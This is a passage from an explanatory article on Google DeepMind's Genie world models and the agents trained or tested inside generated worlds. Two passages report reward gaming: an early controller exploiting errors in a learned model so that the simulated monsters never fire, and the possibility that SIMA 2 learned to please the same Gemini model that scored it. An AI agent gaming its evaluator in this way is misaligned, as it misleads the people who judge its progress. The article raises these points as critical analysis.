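# Google DeepMind's Genie world models and world simulation as a path to AGI

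## World models and the first Genie (February 2024)

Genie is a series of AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Given a picture or a written description, a Genie model generates a world that a person can move through. A neural network, rather than a game engine, produces each frame as the person works the controls. DeepMind presented the first Genie in February 2024, followed by Genie 2 in December 2024, Genie 3 in August 2025 and Genie 4 in October 2026.

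DeepMind built the Genie series mainly for agents rather than human players. Agents are AI systems that observe an environment and choose actions in it to reach a goal. Jack Parker-Holder, who co-leads the project, explained its origin in an August 2025 interview for a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*. In 2022 the team was training agents in simulated environments, but the environments were too few and too alike to reach the generality it wanted, so it set out to train a model that could generate them. DeepMind now describes such models as a key step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks.

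### Training an agent inside a model

A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an action. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, it approximates p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the agent's action. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter, Genie's other co-lead, compares world models with chatbots, saying that a language model predicts the next word while a world model predicts what happens next given what an agent has been doing.

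Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models, which a user can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, which are large networks whose internal representations capture how events tend to unfold. Genie is an explicit world model. Such models appeal to people who train agents because learning directly in the real environment takes many attempts, some of them costly or unsafe, and a new task can mean starting again. An agent can instead practice inside a model of the environment's dynamics, and the same model can serve many tasks.

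The idea of a world model goes back at least to Schmidhuber's 1990 work on recurrent networks, but *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularised the term. The paper described an agent with three parts. One network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers. A second predicted the next list from the current one, the action and a running memory. A controller with only 1,088 parameters picked the action. One test used VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, where the agent had to survive by dodging monsters' fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded the frames and actions from 10,000 runs of random play and trained the predictive network on them. They then trained the controller entirely inside that network's predictions. In the real game, the controller survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to count as solving the task.

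The experiment also showed that an agent's high score inside a learned model is weak evidence of skill outside it. In early runs, the controller exploited errors in the model by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, which didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by adding randomness to the model's predictions. With very little randomness, the controller survived 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, fewer than the 210 achieved by random play. At a better setting, it survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

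Ha and Schmidhuber had a record of every action because they ran the game themselves. Internet video is far more plentiful, but it does not record which button the player pressed. Without that information, a model can learn what tends to happen next but not what the player caused. Parker-Holder summarised the problem to a16z speedrun as "Where do actions come from"? One earlier approach was to pay people to play while logging their key presses, train a model on that sample to recognise actions, and use it to label the remaining video, whereas Genie uses no action labels.

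### Frames into tokens

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) built Genie from a video tokenizer, a latent action model and a dynamics model. They trained the tokenizer first, then the other two together, on 16-frame clips at ten frames a second.

The tokenizer compresses each frame by dividing it into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and replacing each patch with one of 1,024 entries in a codebook. Each entry is a token, the unit of compressed code that a model uses to represent text or video. A decoder learns to rebuild the picture from these tokens. A frame of 160 by 90 pixels gives 40 columns and, after rounding up, 23 rows, for a total of 920 tokens. Each token takes 10 bits, so the frame takes about 9,200 bits, compared with about 346,000 for the raw pixels. The tokens also contain some information about earlier frames, because the encoder uses those as well as the current one.

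Even at this size, video takes a lot of computation. All three parts of Genie are transformers, networks in which each token draws information from others through an operation called attention, and the computation this requires grows with the number of pairs of tokens. Sixteen frames hold 14,720 tokens. If every token attended to every other, each layer would process about 217 million pairs. Bruce and colleagues instead alternated two kinds of layer. In a spatial layer, a token attends only to the 920 tokens of its own frame, and in a temporal layer, only to the tokens at the same position in the 16 frames. Together, the two layers process 16 × 920² + 920 × 16², or about 14 million pairs, roughly a sixteenth as many as one layer of full attention. Doubling the clip's length would roughly double this number, whereas it would quadruple the number for full attention.

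In a comparison of tokenizers of similar size, the version with separate layers produced much better video than the one with full attention and used less memory (0.9 gigabytes against 1.6). Its Fréchet video distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated clips lie from those of real ones, was 81.4, against 272.7 for the full-attention version (lower is better). Bruce and colleagues suspect that the full-attention tokenizer overfitted its training data.

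### Eight codes for an action

The latent action model supplies the missing controls. It infers a code for each action, called a latent action, from the change between video frames, without any record of which button the player pressed. During training, an encoder receives all the frames so far and the next one, and outputs a code. A decoder receives the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, which it has to reconstruct. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error.

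The encoder has access to the next frame. If the code could hold the 9,200 bits that frame needs, the easiest way to cut the error would be to pack the entire frame into the code and have the decoder unpack it. The reconstruction would be excellent, but a player could not produce such a code without already having the next frame. Bruce and colleagues prevented this by allowing only eight codes, so each choice takes 3 bits, about one three-thousandth of what the frame needs.

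Because each code holds only 3 bits, the decoder has to get the scenery, the character's appearance and the direction of a fall from the earlier frames. The 3 bits reduce the error most when they encode changes that affect many pixels and can't be predicted from those frames. In a platform game, where a character runs and jumps across a scrolling landscape seen from the side, these changes usually come from the player's last move. The training objective included no information about buttons, but the codes came to represent moves such as left, right, jump and do nothing, and each kept its meaning from one starting picture to another. Bruce and colleagues chose eight codes as a compromise because they found that more codes helped the model but made it harder to play.

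It is less certain how well the trick works on other footage. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified linear model that training on reconstruction alone leaves traces of background change in the latent action. They also gave the encoder of a later robot model, which used discrete codes, a next frame showing a different robot in the same position. The decoder produced a frame resembling the substitute, so the latent action had carried information about the robot's appearance. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained on varied online video, where people walk into shot and leaves move in the wind. Discrete codes performed little better there than no action information, while continuous codes with limited information did well.

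Platform games, with one character and a handful of moves, look close to the best case for a tiny codebook. But discrete codes have also worked well in some robot research. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 design choices. On a benchmark that changes the robot's starting position, discrete codes gave the best results, with 52% success against 43 to 47% for the alternatives.

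### Generating the next frame

The dynamics model is the part of a world model that predicts the next frame from past frames and an action. Genie's version works on tokens. In training, Bruce and colleagues hid a random share of the tokens, between half and all of them, and trained the network to fill them in from the remaining tokens and the latent actions. To produce a new frame, the network starts with every token hidden and fills them in over 25 passes.

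To play the model, a user supplies a starting picture, which the tokenizer converts to tokens, and picks a number from 0 to 7. The system looks up the matching code, the dynamics model predicts the tokens of the next frame, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into an image. The user then picks another number, and the system adds the new frame to the history it uses for the next prediction. Producing each frame from earlier ones in this way is called autoregressive generation. An ordinary video generator produces a whole clip at once, as Parker-Holder explained in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, so a user cannot step in partway through.

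At this stage most of the latent action model is no longer needed. Its encoder inferred actions from video, but the player now chooses them, and its decoder only provided a training signal. Genie discards both and keeps the eight-entry codebook. The actions are numbered but not labeled, so a new player has to try each one to find out what it does. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on an unfamiliar controller.

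### Data and scale

The training data came from public videos of two-dimensional platform games. A search for titles and descriptions that included words such as "speedrun" or "playthrough" and excluded words such as "unboxing" yielded 55 million 16-second clips, about 244,000 hours. Much of the footage was of poor quality, with many menu screens and streamers' faces. Bruce and colleagues spent about ten hours rating 10,000 videos by hand, then trained a small classifier on the best and worst of them to filter the rest. It kept 6.8 million clips, or 30,000 hours. A test model with 580 million parameters did better when trained on this eighth of the data than on all of it, with a Fréchet video distance of 54.8 compared with 61.4.

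To find out whether size helped, the team trained seven dynamics models ranging from about 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, each on 750 billion tokens. Every increase in size lowered the final training loss, the average error in predicting tokens. Larger batches also lowered the loss for a 2.3-billion-parameter model. Based on these results, Bruce and colleagues trained a dynamics model with 10.1 billion parameters on 942 billion tokens, about one pass through the curated clips. The tokenizer and action model bring the total to 10.7 billion parameters. The scaling curves support the claim that bigger models predict platform-game video better. They don't directly show whether the controls also improve, because the loss measures how well the model predicts tokens, not how much the player influences them.

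### Measuring control

For the controls Bruce and colleagues devised a separate measure. It rests on the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which scores in decibels how closely one image matches another, with higher values for closer matches:

ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂′ₜ)

Here xₜ is the real frame at step t, x̂ₜ is the frame Genie generates from latent actions it inferred from the real clip, and x̂′ₜ is the frame it generates from randomly drawn latent actions. If the latent actions had no effect, both generated frames would be equally far from the real one and the difference would be zero. The team reported the difference at the fourth step, 0.4 seconds into a clip.

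A 2.5-billion-parameter model of platform games scored 1.91 decibels, which means that random actions raised the squared pixel error by a little over half. The codes therefore affect the video, but much of the picture is the same whichever code the player picks. The score was also the reason for giving the action model raw pixels instead of tokens. A token-based version produced slightly better-looking platform video but scored only 1.33, which suggests that the tokenizer discards some information about movement.

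The score measures whether the codes change the image, not whether a given code means the same thing in different scenes. The evidence for that consistency is the sample sequences in the paper. A code that encoded the next frame itself would also score very well, so the score is informative only when considered together with the eight-code limit.

DeepMind did not release Genie's code or weights, so an outside group rebuilt the system on a small scale and measured how much accuracy it loses by inferring actions. In *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration*, Kazemi, Savov and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates its own levels and supplies the true actions. They trained one version with latent actions and another with the real ones, and had each predict ten frames from a single image. On varied test levels, the latent-action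 version reached a PSNR of 23.8, compared with 31.7 for the version with real actions. Both had learned from random play, which seldom gets past the start of a level. After further training on footage from a competent agent, the figures rose to 32.0 and 34.4, though the gap stayed wide on the easier test set of random play. Real action labels give better results where they exist, but most video has none, so latent actions are still useful.

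### Robots and an unseen game

Platform games are a narrow domain, and Bruce and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how widely the method applied. In one they trained a separate model of 2.5 billion parameters on video of robot arms: about 130,000 demonstrations from an earlier Google project, another 209,000 episodes of real robots, and some simulated footage. The datasets included the robots' commands, but the team did not use them. The model again learned codes with consistent meanings, such as down, up and left for the arm, and it reproduced how a bag of crisps deforms in the gripper. This shows that the method does not depend on game footage, but each domain had its own model, so it does not show that one set of controls can cover both. No robot acted on the results.

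The other experiment, on agents, used CoinRun as the unfamiliar game, which was almost certainly not in Genie's training data. The team took video of an expert agent playing the game and used the frozen latent action model to label each transition with one of its eight codes. They then trained a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from its observations, to predict which code the expert would choose.

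The last step was to map the policy's latent codes to real actions, since the game could not be played with the codes themselves. The team took a small set of expert moves labelled with their true actions and listed which actions had occurred under each code. At play time the agent picked a code and then drew a real action from that code's list. With as few as 200 labelled moves, an average of 25 per code, the agent solved as many levels as a comparison agent that had learned from the expert's true actions throughout, in both the easy and the hard version of the game. The mapping did not depend on what was on the screen, so this result would be hard to explain unless each code meant much the same thing everywhere in CoinRun.

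The CoinRun result is good evidence that latent actions can be used to label video, but only within one genre, since CoinRun is itself a two-dimensional platform game. The agent learned from footage of the real game, not inside a generated world, and Genie's dynamics model played no part. Bruce and colleagues also started Genie from pictures of unfamiliar games and produced varied sequences. Training agents in generated worlds had motivated the project, but they trained none in these sequences and wrote only that Genie "could one day" be used for that purpose.

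Genie's limits would have made this hard to attempt. It generated about one frame a second, so one second of play at the footage's rate of 10 frames a second took about ten seconds to generate. Its memory covered only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, and it had to reinvent anything that left the screen for longer. Its worlds therefore had little consistency, the degree to which a generated world stays the same when the user looks away and returns. Bruce and colleagues also report that Genie, like other autoregressive models, could drift into unrealistic futures.

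The paper won a best-paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and its central technique, the latent action model, soon spread beyond games. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) write in *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* that most later latent action models follow the recipe established by Genie and a method called LAPO, and that researchers use them to pretrain robot policies on unlabelled video and to control other world models. DeepMind's own next model, however, which Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues introduced in *Genie 2* in December 2024, took ordinary keyboard and mouse input.

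## Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4: what each model added and where it fails

Genie 2 generates three-dimensional scenes that the user controls with a keyboard and mouse, whereas the first model generated flat platform games controlled by eight numbered codes. The user starts a scene by supplying a single picture. Parker-Holder and colleagues made most of theirs from written descriptions with Imagen 3, Google's image generator, though photographs and concept drawings also worked. The input doesn't mark which part of the picture is the player's character, so the model has to have learned, for example, that the arrow keys should move a robot in a wood and not the trees.

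### Genie 2: diffusion and guidance

The first Genie filled in missing tokens from a fixed codebook, whereas Genie 2 generates frames by diffusion. A diffusion model is trained on real images with random noise mixed in, and it learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time until a picture remains.

Predicting full-size frames would be slow, so Genie 2, like its predecessor, compresses each frame into a small grid of numbers. A large transformer then predicts the next grid from the earlier ones and the latest action. During training, a causal mask like those in language models stops the transformer from using later frames, since they won't exist yet during play.

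Getting such a model to obey the controls takes extra work. A character who is running usually keeps running, so a network can predict the next frame fairly well while paying little attention to the keys. Parker-Holder and colleagues used classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for diffusion models, to strengthen the effect of the action. In its usual form, developers blank out the action in a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. At each step of noise removal the network makes both predictions, and the system combines them:

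ε̂ = ε(z, h, ∅) + w · [ε(z, h, a) − ε(z, h, ∅)]

Here z is the noisy frame, h the history of past frames, a the action, ∅ a blank in place of the action, and ε the network's estimate of the noise. The term in brackets is the difference that the key press makes to the estimate, and the weight w scales that difference. At w = 0 the system ignores the player's action, at w = 1 it uses the ordinary prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates the action's effect. If the network estimates 0.2 for one number in the grid without the key press and 0.5 with it, a weight of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. The standard version needs two predictions instead of one, and a high weight can distort the picture. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not report what weight they chose or how much it improved control.

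DeepMind did not explain where the key presses in Genie 2's training data came from, and described the data only as a large video dataset. The team may have recorded real inputs, or it may have inferred latent actions from the video, as it did for the first Genie, and matched them to keys afterwards. Knowing which would show whether the first Genie's central technique carried over to 3D worlds.

The range of behaviour was much wider than before. Balloons burst, doors opened, barrels exploded when shot, and other characters moved on their own. Some objects that left the screen looked the same when they came back. Pressing different keys from the same starting picture produced different futures, which is useful for training agents because it shows what would have followed from another choice.

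Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, but most of the published examples last 10 to 20 seconds. They also come from the full model, which was too slow to play live. A distilled version, a faster model trained to imitate the full one, ran in real time with lower image quality. The clips therefore fairly represent what the method could generate, but they look better than what a player would have seen. Parker-Holder and colleagues also included a few failures. In one, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing, and in another, a character given a snowboard does parkour instead.

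### Genie 3: real time, and no map

Genie 3 removed the difference between the demonstrated model and the playable one. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a system that starts from a text prompt and generates 720p video at 24 frames a second as the user moves through the scene, which allows about 42 milliseconds per frame. It generates about 1,500 times as many pixels per second as the first Genie.

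Having to consult earlier frames makes it harder for the model to respond in real time. If a user returns to a spot after a minute, the model has to find the relevant information among some 1,440 earlier frames, and repeat this many times a second as new key presses arrive. The first Genie drew on 16 frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter credit "significant technical breakthroughs" for the improvement but do not describe them.

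Users can also type instructions that change the world while it runs, such as altering the weather or adding an object or character. DeepMind calls these changes promptable world events. Developers can use them to create rare situations on demand when training an agent, such as an animal running into the road.

Genie 3 differs from other ways of building a virtual place mainly in that it stores no model of the place. A neural radiance field (NeRF), by contrast, is a network fitted to photographs of one scene that gives the colour and density at any point in space. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a very large number of soft coloured blobs, each with a fixed position. Both produce a picture by calculating what a camera at a given spot would capture. A tower in such a scene stays in place when the user looks away because its position is still stored.

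Genie 3 generates each new frame using only past frames and the user's inputs. If the user looks away from a tower and then turns back, the model generates the tower again because it appeared in earlier frames and training has made the model likely to keep things as they were. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency an emergent capability, meaning that it arose from training without anyone building it in. In one example, trees beside a building go out of view and return unchanged.

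Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that generating frame by frame gives far more dynamic and varied worlds than methods based on explicit geometry. This is plausible for moving water, animals or a sudden storm, since a scene fitted with explicit geometry is static unless someone adds motion to it. But explicit geometry guarantees that a developer can measure distances in the scene, save it or load it into a game engine, and Genie can't guarantee this. Nor is Genie certain to keep a world consistent over time, because small errors in one frame feed into the next. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that because these errors accumulate, generating a world step by step is harder than generating a whole video at once.

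The announcement lists five limits:

- Agents can perform only a narrow range of actions. A typed event may change the world, but that is not the same as an agent changing it.
- Several independent agents in one world are hard to model accurately.
- Real places do not come out with perfect geographic accuracy.
- Text is often legible only when the prompt supplies it.
- A session lasts a few minutes, not hours.

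The limited range of actions most directly affects DeepMind's purpose. An agent that can walk around a kitchen but can't pick up a knife will learn to navigate there but will learn little about cooking.

### Project Genie and the games industry

At first only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. In January 2026 Google opened it to US subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, through a web app called Project Genie. Users described a place and a character, adjusted a preview image and explored the result for up to 60 seconds. The app initially lacked promptable events. A reporter for The Verge used it to make crude imitations of Nintendo games and found the controls slow to respond.

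Investors reacted more strongly than the reviewers. The day after the launch, shares in Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, fell by more than a fifth, and shares in the games platform Roblox fell by more than a tenth. Shares in Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, also fell. Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, called world models an accelerator for the company rather than a threat, arguing that developers could turn generated video into first drafts of scenes and refine them in Unity's engine.

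Project Genie gave little reason to think it would soon replace game engines. A game needs rules that hold for hours, a score that stays correct and a way to save, but Project Genie only let users move around a world for a minute. The share prices make more sense as a bet on the technology's future, or on cheaper early design work, than as a judgment of what it could do that week.

In May 2026 DeepMind added Street View, Google's collection of street-level photographs, to Project Genie to simulate real streets, according to *Frontier AI Opportunities*, a digest of AI news. This addresses the third limit listed above. The photographs show what a street looked like from where the camera stood, but a model that works frame by frame still has to fill in whatever they leave out, so the simulated street can look convincing without being accurate.

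### Genie 4: sound, speech and a second model in charge of events

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a real-time simulation with its own audio, better physics, more natural human movement and steering by Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. The model accepts text and images as starting points and still runs at 720p and 24 frames a second.

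Genie 4's most obvious addition is sound. The model generates background noise to suit the scene without being prompted, and characters can talk to each other or react aloud to what happens around them. Users can also change more of the world by typing than they could before. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that they can change the weather, move the camera and introduce people or objects partway through.

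Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, another Google model, which turns text, images and sound into video. Google says Omni grounds the simulation in how real things look and behave. A third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, works alongside Genie 4 while the world is running. When a prompt describes a complicated sequence of events, Flash breaks the goal into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it and keeps the steps on track. If the user interrupts with an unplanned request, Flash revises the steps. In Gangwar's account, Flash guides the events while Genie 4 generates the images. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) blurred this division by calling Flash the new underlying engine.

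The arrangement makes sense because a model that predicts the next frame has no plan for what should happen 40 seconds later. If a user asks for a storm that builds until a boat breaks loose from its mooring, something has to track whether the storm has started and when the rope should break. A separate model can do that by monitoring the output. It is less clear whether that model can stop a window from moving along a wall, because a list of events omits most of the details in a frame.

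Google calls Genie 4 early and experimental, and Gangwar notes that longer sessions can produce visual inconsistencies. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can drift over time, and gives the imagined example of a castle that has gained a tower by the time the visitor returns. A film-maker trying out a shot could tolerate this drift, but it would be unacceptable to a designer building a lasting game world. It would also cause trouble for an agent whose task depended on remembering where something was.

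Only trusted testers could use Genie 4 at launch, but access has widened quickly. On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced its release to eligible AI Ultra subscribers. Members of the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list, according to *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026) on the Japanese news site らぼまる. On 19 November, Google announced in *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) that developers could connect their own software to the model.

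The developer release also brought the most detailed figures so far, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 collected in *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026). On a fast connection, the picture responds to a key press in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and to a typed change in one to two seconds. At 24 frames a second, 5 to 12 frames pass before a key press takes effect. Network delays above 150 milliseconds cause obvious stuttering, and for now Google serves the model only from data centres in the United States.

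Video output costs about $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour. At that price, a thousand hours of practice for an agent would cost $363,000. The highest of the three listed customer tiers allows ten sessions at once. DeepMind's own costs are presumably lower, but the price puts a practical limit on the "unlimited curriculum" of training worlds that Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe, at least for researchers outside Google.

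### One minute, two minutes or several

Reports seem to disagree on how long these worlds stay consistent. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote in 2025 that Genie 3 stays consistent for "a few minutes", and the abstract of a later NeurIPS talk, *Genie 3*, also gives a figure of minutes. But Gangwar writes that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. If these figures measure the same thing, Genie 4 is no better than Genie 3 and might be worse.

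The figures measure different things. Session length is how long the service lets a user continue. Visual memory is how far back the model can use what it has already shown, which for Genie 3 is up to about a minute. Consistency is how long the world as a whole stays coherent, and it can last longer than visual memory. If a user keeps looking back at the same house, the house keeps appearing in the recent frames, so it may stay the same for several minutes. If the user last saw the house 90 seconds ago, it is no longer in Genie 3's memory, and the model has to invent it again.

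The doubling almost certainly refers to session length. According to gen-ai.news, the maximum duration of an experience rose from one minute to roughly two, and one minute was the cap in Project Genie. A later change to Genie 3 supports this reading. In November, 凤凰网 reports, Google extended Genie 3 sessions in Project Genie to three minutes, longer than the figure given for Genie 4 at its launch. Google did this by changing a setting, not by improving the model's memory, so the two-minute figure is little evidence that Genie 4 remembers more than Genie 3 did.

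The original 60-second cap also meant that Project Genie users could hardly ever have seen Genie 3 forget something because it had happened too long ago, since the model's visual memory lasts about a minute. Three-minute sessions are long enough for users to notice this weakness.

| Model | Input | Resolution | Speed | Duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | Picture, then one of eight latent actions | 160 × 90 | About 1 frame a second | Memory of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play | No public release |
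| Genie 2 (December 2024) | Picture, then keyboard and mouse | 360p | Real time only in a weaker distilled version | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | No public release |
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | Text, then navigation controls and typed events | 720p | 24 frames a second | A few minutes in research use; in Project Genie 60 seconds, later three minutes | Small test group, then AI Ultra subscribers from January 2026 |
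| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Text or images, then keyboard and typed changes | 720p | 24 frames a second | About two minutes at launch | Trusted testers, then AI Ultra subscribers and developers from November 2026 |

### What outsiders cannot check

Bruce and colleagues published the first Genie's size, its scores, and the amount and source of its training video in enough detail for an outside group to rebuild it at a smaller scale. The announcements of Genie 2 and Genie 3 give no parameter count, training video source or benchmark results. Their evidence consists of recordings that DeepMind selected and phrases such as "largely consistent". Gangwar's report on Genie 4 contains no such figures either.

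Without the training data, nobody outside DeepMind can tell whether a generated world is really new or closely resembles footage the model was trained on. This matters because the system is meant to prepare agents for unfamiliar situations. Readers also have no scores to show how often a world becomes incoherent, or whether Genie 3 responds to controls more accurately than Genie 2. DeepMind has disclosed neither the size of these models nor most of their design, so other researchers cannot say how much of the progress came from new ideas and how much from more computing power.

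Developers can now test some of this with Genie 4. A researcher could walk past a landmark, look away for a set time, turn back and compare the two views, then repeat the test with longer gaps until the landmark changed. A hundred two-minute trials would cost about $1,210. The results would show how long objects last, but not why they disappear. Genie 4 generates each frame from a rolling window of recent ones and keeps no lasting 3D scene, according to 凤凰网, and a user cannot re-enter a session once it has ended. To try a different move just before an error, the researcher would have to rebuild the whole history from the first frame.

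## What agents have done in generated worlds

DeepMind claims that generated worlds have practical uses for agents. A developer could test a finished agent there to see how it copes with unfamiliar places, or train the agent there so that its policy changes with experience. The agent could also use the world to plan, trying actions in simulation before choosing one in reality. Testing requires the least from the simulator, because an agent that isn't learning cannot adapt to the simulator's faults. Most of what DeepMind has shown with Genie is testing, and much of it is recordings without a success rate.

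### Testing agents in Genie worlds

SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) is a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, using only the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse. To test it in Genie 2, Parker-Holder and colleagues generated a picture of a forest path between two houses, one with a red door and one with a blue door. In the resulting scene, they told SIMA to open each door in turn. To check whether the scene stayed consistent, they also told SIMA to turn around and go behind the house.

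Both instructions start from the same picture, so an agent that always walked to the same house would fail one of them. The published clips demonstrate that the two systems work together, but the team did not report how many attempts it made, and an agent that picked a door at random would get both instructions right a quarter of the time.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter repeated the test in Genie 3 with a newer version of SIMA and several goals in each world. Genie 3 received the agent's navigation actions but not its goal. A video model given the goal of opening the blue door could generate the door opening whatever the agent did, so the test would show little about the agent. The evidence is again a set of recordings.

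SIMA 2 followed in November 2025. The technical report *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. DeepMind trained the agent on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning in games and research environments. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

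The team then tried SIMA 2 in places it had not trained in. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. In photorealistic towns and landscapes generated by Genie 3, it found its way to places and objects that the team named. The team calls the Genie trial qualitative, so SIMA 2's ability to cope with new games is much better documented than its ability to cope with Genie's worlds.

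### Checking a simulator against real robots

The best evidence that a generated world can predict real performance comes from Veo, Google's video generator, rather than Genie. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, trained Veo 2 further on robot video. The resulting model takes the current image and a planned sequence of robot poses, and predicts what the robot's four cameras will show.

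The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. They ran each version on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in simulation and on real robots. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded. Across the study, the team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

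The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also did well at predicting what would make a task harder. The team edited the starting pictures to add a new background, a small or large distracting toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation:

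MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order]

Here n is the number of items ranked, R is the real success rate, and the last term is 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and 0 otherwise. The measure therefore penalises a swap more when the real success rates are further apart. If a simulator ranked five conditions correctly except for swapping two with real success rates of 60% and 55%, each of those two would contribute 0.05, and the average over all five would be 0.02. The edited scenes scored 0.06, so the simulator misordered only conditions of similar difficulty.

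A developer mainly needs the ranking to choose between two versions of a policy, but deciding whether a robot is safe enough to sell requires the actual failure rate, which this simulator does not give.

Simulation can still expose particular dangers. When told to quickly "grab the red block", a simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The team reproduced both failures in reality with props. This is a promising use of generated worlds because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test with props. A clean result in simulation is weaker evidence, since the simulator may have missed a danger.

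### Waymo's rare events

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has built a simulator on Genie 3. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) explains that most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road recordings, which rarely, if ever, include things like tornadoes or elephants. Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of video. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar readings, the laser distance measurements its cars use.

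Engineers can control how the simulated car drives, change where roads and other vehicles are, or alter the whole scene with a written description. This lets them simulate what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. A scene reconstructed with Gaussian splatting breaks down when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, because the cameras didn't record what is there. A generative model fills in those missing areas with plausible detail.

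Waymo's demonstrations include a flooded cul-de-sac, a truck facing the wrong way and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Waymo did not report how closely the simulated sensor readings match real ones or whether the simulator has improved its cars' driving. The simulator is most valuable for rare events that Waymo has not recorded, but these are also the hardest to check because the company has no real data to compare them with.

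It is also unclear whether Waymo uses these scenes to train its driving system or only to test it. Waymo writes about preparing the system and about a tougher safety benchmark, which fits testing at least as well as training. But Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) says the technology trains in the generated worlds.

### SIMA 2 learns inside Genie 3

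The SIMA Team has trained its SIMA 2 agent in Genie worlds, using a method it first tried in ASKA, a Viking survival game the agent had never played. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that seems achievable, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model scores the recording from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the cycle without adding human demonstrations.

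To measure improvement, the team first kept the list of ASKA tasks fixed. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. However, the same model awarded these scores and supplied the training signal, so the agent could have learned to earn higher scores without getting better at the game.

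Another experiment in ASKA makes that explanation less likely. After training with the full cycle, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions through the game's early stages and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than it had before. Building the shelter requires the right materials and tools, regardless of how Gemini would score the video.

The team trained the agent on tasks in urban worlds generated by Genie 3 and tested it on tasks in natural ones. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop or walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural tasks.

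This measured result shows more than memorisation of particular scenes. But Gemini again supplied both the training signal and the final scores, and this time no game provided an independent check. Genie 3 also generated both the training and test worlds, so the agent could have improved by learning quirks they share, such as the way doors open or the ground responds to walking, that are useless elsewhere. The technical report's description of the Genie training as a "first preliminary working example" fits the evidence better than "a major milestone", the phrase used in *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's blog post announcing the agent.

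### Dreamer 4: from a learned model to the real game

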